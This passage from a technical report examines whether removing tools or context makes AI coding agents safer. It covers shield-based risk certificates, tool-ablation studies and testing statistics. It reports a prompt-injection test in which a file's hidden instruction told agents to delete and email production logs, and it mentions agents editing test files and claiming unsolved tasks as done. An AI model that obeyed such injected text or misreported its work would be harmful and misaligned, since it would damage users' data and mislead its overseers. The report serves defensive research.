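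Information can have similar effects. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a game in which one player guesses whether a card is red or black, and a second player hears that guess before making their own. If the guesses match, each player gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best by guessing the opposite colour, and each wins $3 on average. If both see the card first, both name its true colour and get $2, so the extra information makes both worse off.

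Even information that only one player receives can hurt that player. In an example from Bertschinger and colleagues, two manufacturers choose how much to produce. If they choose at the same time, they earn equal profits. If one firm sees its rival's decision before choosing, the rival can commit to a large output, and the firm's best response is to produce less. The firm would have been better off not seeing the decision, but it can't convincingly promise to ignore what it sees.

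Zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, are an exception. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove that, under broad conditions, extra information in such a game can't hurt the player who receives it. If an attacker and the company had exactly opposed interests and both played optimally, withholding a document from the attacker would never help the attacker. Real conflicts are rarely exactly zero-sum, and the company may not play optimally.

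For coding agents, the most common reaction to a restriction is probably that people trust the agent with more. Anthropic's documentation presents this as an advantage of sandboxing, which confines an agent's commands to specified folders and network addresses. Within those limits, Claude Code can "work more freely" without asking permission for each command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use.

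This can be a good trade, but the company has to weigh what it gains against what it loses. Suppose that 1% of the agent's commands would delete something important. At first the agent runs 10 commands a day and a reviewer stops half of the harmful ones, so it makes one harmful deletion every 20 days on average. The company then blocks all outgoing connections and, feeling reassured, lets the agent run 200 commands a day without review. The agent can no longer send data out, but it now makes an average of two harmful deletions a day.

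People can also give an agent more permission without changing its tools. Anthropic describes users who get tired of constant permission requests and switch them all off. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, citing Anthropic's research, reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

The company can account for such reactions by comparing the configurations that will be in use, including the permissions people will grant after a restriction. A structural bound that already assumes every request is approved still holds if people approve more requests, unless they also give the agent tools or credentials that the bound left out.

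### Risk certificates computed from logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) turns the decision-process argument into a practical method. A filter, called a shield, sits between the model and its tools and allows only certain calls in each state. The method uses records of earlier runs to compute an upper limit on the probability that any model behind the shield causes irreversible harm during a task.

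The method has five steps:

1. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent can write files" and "the agent is in a protected folder". The true and false answers together make up the state, which replaces the full transcript.
2. They sort tool calls into a fixed list of types. One type stops the task and hands control to a person.
3. For each state and type of call, they estimate from the logs how often each next state follows.
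4. They surround each estimate with a set of probabilities that the logs don't rule out.
5. They compute the highest risk over all permitted calls and all the probabilities in those sets.

In symbols, let $D(s)$ be the calls the shield permits in state $s$ and $C_{s,a}$ the set of probabilities from step 4. The bound is

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \; \max_{q \in C_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} q(s')\, \bar V_{k-1}(s')$$

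This is the earlier recursion with an extra maximum, because the true probabilities are unknown. The size of $C_{s,a}$ depends on the number of observations $n$, the number of possible next states $k'$, the number $R$ of state-and-call pairs with uncertain results, and the accepted chance $\delta$ that the logs mislead:

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \ln \frac{(2^{k'} - 2)R}{\delta}}$$

With 4,000 observations, four possible next states, 100 pairs and $\delta = 5\%$, $\beta$ is about 0.07. The calculation can then move up to half of $\beta$, about 3.6 percentage points of probability, from the safest next states to the most dangerous ones. Baheri and Wei fix the number of observations before they look at the logs, because the agent's earlier results affect which calls it makes later. If a pair has too few observations, the calculation uses the pair's worst possible result.

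With confidence $1-\delta$, the bound then holds for every model that the shield constrains, including one that tries to cause harm. Because the bound depends on evidence about the surroundings and not on the model's behavior, a developer can replace the model and keep the certificate, but a new version of a tool may make the logs out of date.

The certificate depends on four main assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail at the coding company |
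|---|---|
| The next state depends only on the current facts and the call | An earlier command made a folder public, and no fact records this |
| Harm is permanent | Someone restores a deleted file, so the bound counts harm that was later repaired |
| Stopping is always possible and safe | The agent stops halfway through moving a database, which leaves it unusable |
| The probabilities don't depend on which model made the call | A manager confirms requests more readily for a model with a good record |

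Only the failure in the second row is harmless, because it makes the bound too conservative. The engineers also have to list every state that a call could lead to, because omitting one breaks the guarantee, just as omitting a tool does.

Baheri and Wei first tested their method on a grid of 49 cells with a forbidden block in the middle, where they could calculate the true risk exactly. Moves went astray 16% of the time. Without a shield, the worst possible controller almost always entered the block within 16 steps. A shield built from 12,000 recorded runs reduced the true worst-case risk to 0.9%, with a certified limit of 7.2%, but it forbade about half of all moves. They then built new shields from 100 fresh sets of runs at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed below the certified limit every time.

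Baheri and Wei's second test used a small file system and the logs of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A simpler method treated the observed frequencies as exact, so it gave the unseen dangers a probability of zero and certified zero risk, yet an adversarial controller caused harm every time. Their shield stopped that controller completely and forbade only 4.2% of the state-and-call pairs. A cruder rule that forbade every pair seen fewer than ten times was also safe, but forbade 80.2% of the pairs.

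They then tested seven controllers with and without this shield: the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 language models, each model at two temperature settings. Without the shield, between zero and 84.7% of each controller's runs were unsafe. With it, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe, and one model completed more tasks than it did without the shield. In 39 of each controller's 150 runs, the first file it read would contain a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the largest model at the lower temperature obeyed in 31 of those runs, whereas the shield blocked the deletion every time.

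Blocking a call can change what a model tries next. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) ran 389 tasks with and without a different filter. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the filter, and five succeeded only with it. Baheri and Wei's bound allows for such changes in the model's behavior because it covers every sequence of permitted calls, whatever prompted them.

The assumption about the recorded facts is the hardest to check. Baheri and Wei tested whether the previous state still helped to predict the next one. With all their facts in place, they found no problem in the file system. When they removed the fact that recorded whether the agent had confirmation, they detected a problem in four of the seven state-and-call pairs the test could examine. A clean result doesn't prove the assumption, because the test can miss older events and rare states. They also calculate that if the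 assumption fails and the rest of the transcript can change the next-state probabilities by at most $\eta$ in total, the limit for a task of $T$ calls rises by at most $T\eta/2$. Even an $\eta$ of 0.02 could add ten percentage points to the limit over ten calls.

Forbidding more calls never raises $\bar V$, so a certificate for one shield also covers every stricter one. This holds even when a restriction makes an agent's behaviour worse. In the file clean-up example, a valid certificate for one use with both tools available would have to allow a risk of at least 20%, because some model might always choose the crude tool. Removing the careful tool would raise the agent's actual risk from 1.95% to 20%, but the certificate would still be valid.

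Baheri and Wei explicitly exclude surroundings that adapt to the agent's identity, and their calculation also assumes that the surroundings don't respond to the shield. If the coding company's managers approve more once the agent has fewer tools, logs from before the restriction no longer reflect how they behave. The company would then have to collect new logs or assume in its calculation that the managers approve everything.

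## Measuring what the agent does when tools or context are removed

The file clean-up agent in the previous section became ten times as dangerous when it lost its careful tool, but those figures were hypothetical. In experiments with real language models, removing a tool can also either improve or worsen performance. Most of these experiments measure ordinary success, such as correct answers or repaired bugs, and few measure harm, so we have to infer what each result implies for outcomes a company wants to prevent.

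### An unneeded tool that stopped models from answering

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, tested what happens when a model has one tool it doesn't need. They wrote 500 pairs of questions, 50 in each of ten subjects, with one tool per subject. The first question in a pair requires the tool. The second is on the same subject, but the tool can't answer it and the model can answer it from memory. For example, the weather tool looks up current conditions, so one question asks for the current weather in Paris, and its partner might ask which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

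Six models answered the second question in each pair under three conditions: without the tool, with the tool available, and with the tool available just after they had used it for the first question. The instructions didn't tell the models whether to use the tool. The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool available | Called the unneeded tool | Correct with the tool and an extra instruction |
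|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Average | 98.2% | 63.5% | 24.6% | 88.0% |

GPT-OSS and Grok were almost unaffected. Flash-Lite lost 76 percentage points but called the tool in fewer than 8% of runs, so most of its failures can't have come from using it. In one case, it correctly identified an anemometer without the weather tool, but with the tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama called the tool in most runs, so unnecessary calls probably explain more of its losses.

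Paturi and colleagues suspected that some models treated a narrow tool as a limit on what they were allowed to answer. To test this, they told the models in a four-sentence instruction that tools are optional, that having one doesn't limit their general knowledge, and that they should answer directly if no tool fits. The average rose to 88.0%, which recovers about 70% of the loss. However, four of the six models did slightly or moderately worse on the questions that did need the tool. GPT-OSS, for example, called the needed tool 72.4% of the time, down from 94.4%. Llama improved on those questions, from 35.0% to 87.2%.

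The third condition, in which the model had just used the tool, changed many individual answers without always changing the overall score much. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 3.4 points lower than in the second condition, but 64 answers that had become wrong in that condition were right again, and 81 that had stayed right were now wrong. A company that compared only the two average scores would conclude that the earlier conversation had little effect.

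None of this affects what the models can reach, since each could have given the same correct answer in every condition.

The experiment has several limits. Each model answered each question once per condition, and the paper reports no confidence intervals. The grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models under test. Some questions appeared more than once. The models gave single answers and did not carry out long tasks. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in newer ones. Two of the six barely reacted, which suggests that its size depends on how developers train a model.

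The questions were also harmless, but the result matters for safety testing. Suppose a company tests a customer-service assistant that has only an order-lookup tool, and finds that it declines to discuss anything except orders. If a developer later removes the tool as a precaution, the assistant may start answering questions it used to decline, including some the company doesn't want it to answer. Paturi and colleagues also cite evidence of the opposite effect, a 2026 study by Yu, Carroll and Bentley in which adding tools led to more policy violations under identical prompts.

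### When calling a tool costs more than the tool gives back

A tool that is relevant to the task can also lower a model's score. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three models school arithmetic problems, most with distracting text added. All three models did better when they reasoned in ordinary text than when they worked with a calculator tool.

To find out why, the researchers introduced the tool in three steps. They first made the model write in the format of tool calls without giving it a tool, then let it call a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful, and finally gave it a real one.

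| | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with reasoning alone | 90.7% | 85.4% | 91.4% |
| Change from the format | −4.0 | −0.6 | −12.8 |
| Change from calling a dummy tool | −37.9 | −54.2 | −27.6 |
| Change from making the tool work | +27.8 | +21.4 | +24.8 |
| Correct with the calculator | 76.6% | 52.1% | 75.8% |

Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the first two steps a "tool-use tax". The real calculator helped, but by less than this loss. The split between the second and third steps is less certain than the total, because a calculator that returns nothing useful may mislead the model. If so, the table overstates the loss from calling a tool and the benefit of a working one by the same amount.

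Distracting text doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap, although the paper presents the gap as a weakness in the presence of such text. In the paper's own figures, the gap was slightly larger on the base version of the problems for all three models. The type of task matters more. On questions that required finding facts in several passages, the models lost at most 2.5 points by using tools.

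These models could do the arithmetic unaided, so they had little to gain from a calculator. A model that handles tool calls badly may also fail at a harmful task, such as leaking a file, for the same reason that it fails to add up a bill. This protection would disappear if the company installed a model that calls tools more reliably.

### Shorter tool lists

GitHub reports that its programming assistant, Copilot Chat, improved in the VS Code editor after the company cut the default set of tools from about 40 to 13. On software benchmarks with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agents with the full set solved 2 to 5 percentage points fewer tasks. They also ignored explicit instructions, misused tools and made unnecessary calls. The smaller set reduced the average response time by 0.4 seconds.

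GitHub kept the other tools available in four groups that the agent can open when it needs them, so the change shortened the model's initial context without changing what the agent can do. The change might still reduce harm if some of the ignored instructions were prohibitions, but GitHub doesn't report how often the agent broke a prohibition.

Long tool lists don't reduce every model's performance. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant tools to a set of tasks until the list exceeded 300 tools. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 completed markedly fewer tasks as the list grew, while the scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 stayed largely the same.

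An extra tool can also hinder a system that improves itself. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an evolving harness, in which a model examines the agent's failed runs and then rewrites its instructions, memory and tools. In one test on C++ code, they installed a tool for finding duplicated code before the process began. The agent started at 11.1% in both versions. Without the tool, its score on new tasks rose to 22.2%; with the tool, it fell to 9.3%. According to the paper, the process spent its rounds fitting the tool in instead of writing useful rules. The researchers ran each version only once, so chance could account for much of the gap.

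### Removing or adding text

Many software projects include an instruction file for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness adds to the context. Two studies from 2026 compared agents with and without these files, and neither found a significant effect on success.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents on 300 established software repair tasks and 138 new tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Model-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the established tasks and 2 points on the new ones, while the developers' own files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21). The generated files significantly raised costs, by 20% on the established tasks and 23% on the new ones.

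Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, three times each. Claude Code passed 55.6% of runs when given the whole context file and 53.3% without it. Codex passed 56.9% with the file and 58.8% without. These results don't rule out a sizeable effect, because in Khatri's simulations a study of 17 tasks would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time.

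The files changed how the agents worked but hardly changed how often they succeeded. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, agents used the Python package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. In one of Khatri's projects, the file contained a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, though this comparison covers only a few tasks.

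When the concern is harm, such changes in behavior may matter more than the success rate. If one sentence can make an agent use a package manager over a hundred times as often, another might do the same for a deletion command. Researchers who counted only repaired bugs could easily miss that increase.

Added text can also greatly raise an agent's success rate if it corrects a mistake the agent keeps making. In the main experiment by Yang and colleagues, the evolved harness raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on new C++ tasks from 12.9% to 87.1%, mostly by adding written rules and reminders. At the start, the agent had edited the project's test files in 16 of 18 failures. These edits clashed with tests the grader added later, so even a correct repair scored zero. The harness then gained a rule against changing test files. GPT-5-mini made this mistake less often, and its score didn't change significantly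 in any of eight programming languages.

The size of that gain depends partly on how the benchmark grades repairs. But the example shows how removing context can make an unwanted action more common. Removing the rule would make the configuration smaller, but Haiku would probably go back to editing test files. To prevent such edits under every configuration, a company would have to block them in software.

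### Tools with no substitute

In the comparisons of coding tools described earlier, a shell or a Python tool could replace whatever the researchers removed. Removing a tool limits an agent much more when it has no substitute. Without a weather service or some other source of current data, a model can only guess what the weather is in Paris now.

In *Eta Given Delta*, Iskandar and Gamez (2026) removed tools in two steps from agents that diagnose and repair software faults. Every agent kept its shell and file tools. Some could also read the software's logs, its developers' chat messages and their list of known problems.

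| Extra tools available | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, chat and problem list | 8 of 25 solved | 9 of 25 solved |
| Logs only | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| None | 6 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

Removing the chat and the problem list made almost no difference. When the logs were removed too, one model solved three fewer tasks and the other solved four fewer. We would expect this, since logs often record the exact error, but the evidence from 25 tasks is weak. A sign test, which treats each task whose result changed as a coin toss, would give p-values of 0.25 and 0.125 even if every changed task went from solved to unsolved. However, Iskandar and Gamez ran each set of tasks twice and got consistent results. The agents still solved five or six tasks without the logs, so the logs made success more likely on this benchmark but weren't always necessary.

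Li and colleagues found much larger losses. Their 47 tasks take place in simulated applications for messaging, shopping, share trading and similar work, with over 300 tools. A program compares the final state of each application with the correct one to count the required changes the agent made and any unintended ones. The researchers compared the full tool list with three alternatives: the 60 tools that a search program ranked most relevant to the task, the top 30, and a single search tool that the model could use to find others as it worked.

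| Tools provided | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: unintended changes | Claude Opus 4: success | Claude Opus 4: unintended changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 55.3% | 4.4 | 41.8% | 7.4 |
| 60 selected | 27.7% | 3.0 | 24.8% | 3.6 |
| 30 selected | 13.5% | 2.8 | 11.3% | 2.3 |
| Search tool | 36.9% | 5.9 | 25.5% | 5.6 |

The table gives unintended changes per 100 required ones. Success fell sharply under all three alternatives, probably because the search program matched tools to the wording of the request. It could easily miss a tool for a step the request didn't mention, such as unblocking a contact before sending a message.

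The effect on harm depends on how we count harm. With 30 selected tools, Gemini made fewer unintended changes than with the full list, but it also completed only 22% of the required changes, down from 86%. For every 100 required changes it completed, unintended ones rose from about 5 to about 13. If someone at the company retries each failed job until it succeeds, this rate is the better measure. With the search tool, Gemini succeeded less often than with the full list and made more unintended changes by both measures.

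Li and colleagues also found that agents often skipped checks. For example, an agent might pay for everything in a shopping cart without looking at what was already there, and so buy something the user didn't ask for. If a restriction removed the tool for viewing the cart, even an agent that had learned to check couldn't avoid this mistake.

### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

Removing a powerful tool is most likely to reduce harm without reducing success when a weaker tool can do the same job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases, although a less privileged one would have been enough.

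One example is a coding assistant that has to summarise the open problems in one code repository. It needs two read-only tools for that repository, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. With only the two tools it needs, the assistant can still write its summary, and an attacker who takes control of it can do much less.

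But a tool with fewer privileges isn't always safer in use. The careful clean-up tool in the earlier example might need permission to inspect every running program, while the crude one needs only permission to delete files in a single folder. If the company ranked the two by privilege, it would keep the crude tool even though the careful one is safer.

Parkinson and colleagues propose making agents aware of how much authority they use. An agent would start with little authority and borrow more from a limited budget, and while planning it could see how much of the budget each permission would use. On their suggested scale, permission to write uses three times as much as permission to read, and administrative control uses nine times as much. The amount also rises as the agent comes closer to combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something outside. It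 is multiplied by 1.5 if the agent has one of the three and by 3 if it has two, and the agent can't borrow the third however much budget it has left.

Software outside the agent would enforce the budget and the forbidden combination, so both would be structural limits if the software works as described. Whether a model would respond to prices by choosing weaker tools depends on its behaviour, and the paper leaves that question to future experiments.

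### How to test a restriction

The published results vary so much between models that a company can't use them to predict how its own agent will behave. It needs trials of its own, and the following procedure is a reasonable minimum:

1. **Choose nested configurations.** The smaller one should contain nothing that the larger one lacks. Keep the model version, settings, other instructions and starting files the same.
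2. **Choose ordinary tasks and risky ones.** A risky task gives the agent a realistic chance to cause harm. For example, it might have to clear out old files when one of them is still in use.
3. **Run every task under every configuration.** Start each run from a fresh copy of the files, and mix the order so that a change at the model's provider doesn't affect only one configuration.
4. **Repeat some or all of the runs.** The same model can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time.
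5. **Record the agent's tool calls.** In particular, note whether it used the tool that the company plans to remove, and what it did when that tool was missing.
6. **Check the final state independently.** A program or person should examine the files and logs, since the agent's own report may be wrong.
7. **Report success and harm separately.** A single score can hide an increase in harm behind an increase in success.

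The sixth step matters because agents often stop with the work unfinished or wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a set of 1,750 runs in which one model submitted work every time but, according to an outside check, solved only 44% of its tasks.

To find out whether losing the tool or losing its description changed the agent's behaviour, the company can add a third configuration that keeps the description but returns an error whenever the agent calls the tool. This configuration resembles the dummy calculator and has the same weakness, because the errors may themselves change what the agent does next.

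The company should also check that its ordinary tasks are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent it is testing, because a task the agent always or never solves can't reveal a difference. Tasks that suit one agent may not suit another. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six had mixed results for only one agent.

### A worked comparison

Suppose the coding company wants to know whether removing the shell from {read, write, test, shell} makes its agent safer. As shown earlier, the configurations with and without the shell have the same closure, and neither can leak customer data if outgoing connections are blocked. Both can damage files unrelated to the task, so the company tests for that. The figures below are hypothetical.

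The company first runs 200 ordinary tasks once under each configuration.

| | Solved without the shell | Not solved without the shell |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the shell | 112 | 14 |
| Not solved with the shell | 34 | 40 |

The agent solves 126 tasks with the shell (63%) and 146 without it (73%). Only the 48 tasks with different results tell the company anything about the direction of the effect. Let $b$ be the 34 tasks that the agent solved only without the shell, $c$ the 14 it solved only with the shell, and $n$ the total number of tasks. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

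$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives 10 percentage points, plus or minus 6.6. If the company had used two unrelated sets of 200 tasks with the same success rates, the margin would have been about 9.1 points. Tasks that are hard for one configuration tend to be hard for others. Jarmak recommends comparing results task by task because this removes that shared variation.

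The company then runs 300 risky tasks once under each configuration. The agent damages unrelated files in none of the runs with the shell and in six of the runs without it, because without the shell it writes its own clean-up scripts and some of them delete too much. The outcome differs between configurations on only these six tasks, and all six are worse without the shell, so a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.03. The estimated rate of harm without the shell is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

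Removing the shell therefore improved the agent's ordinary work but also made it more likely to damage files. A company that tracked only completed tasks would have seen the improvement and missed the increased risk of damage.

The record of tool calls shows why the clean result with the shell was a poor guide to what the agent does without it. If the agent used the shell in 240 of those 300 runs, only the other 60 could also have happened without it. Even those 60 may not be typical, since the agent may have skipped the shell because the tasks were easy.

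### When no harm occurs

Zero harmful runs out of 300 doesn't mean that the risk is zero. By the earlier formula for repeated tasks, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the risk per run. For a 95% upper limit, we find the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

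| Runs without harm | 95% upper limit on the risk per run |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The company can therefore put the risk on tasks like these below about 1% when the agent has the shell. If it counts only the 60 runs in which the agent didn't use the shell, the upper limit on the risk is about 5%, which is consistent with the 2% it found after removing the shell.

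Repeated runs of one task don't count as fully independent. Suppose the company had used 100 tasks and run each three times, again without harm. If the agent behaves identically every time it meets a given task, the repeats add nothing and the limit is 3%, not 1%. In general, $n$ tasks with $m$ runs each are worth roughly

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs, where $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 runs count as 150, and the limit is about 2%.

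New tasks are therefore usually more valuable than repeats. Khatri estimates that a study would need 120 to 200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in success. Khatri's conclusion that adding repeats barely helps seems too strong, because in the same simulations, going from three repeats to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point difference across 17 tasks from 13% to 58%. But repeats can't show how the agent handles a kind of task that isn't in the test.

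Repeated runs also help in investigating a failure. The company could rerun the six tasks in which the agent caused harm, 20 times each under both configurations. Suppose the agent causes harm in 54 of 120 runs without the shell and in three of 120 with it. Then it was partly luck that the agent originally caused no harm with the shell. The company shouldn't use these rates as estimates for risky tasks in general, because it chose these six tasks based on the harm the agent had already caused.

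Testing many configurations weakens each limit, because the more configurations the company tests, the more likely it is that one of them looks clean by chance. If it tested 19 configurations separately and wanted all 19 upper limits to hold together with 95% confidence, a safe limit for each clean result would be about $6/n$, twice the usual figure.

A clean test also covers only tasks like those in the sample. An attacker who can write to a file or web page that the agent reads will look for the rare input that causes harm rather than choose tasks at random. The company can include known attacks among its risky tasks, but the $3/n$ rule gives no limit for attacks nobody has thought of.

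Even for ordinary use, these limits on the risk may be too high. After 1,000 clean runs, the risk could still be 0.3% per run. An agent doing 200 such tasks a day could then cause harm about every other day. To support a limit of one in a million, the company would need about three million independent runs without a failure.
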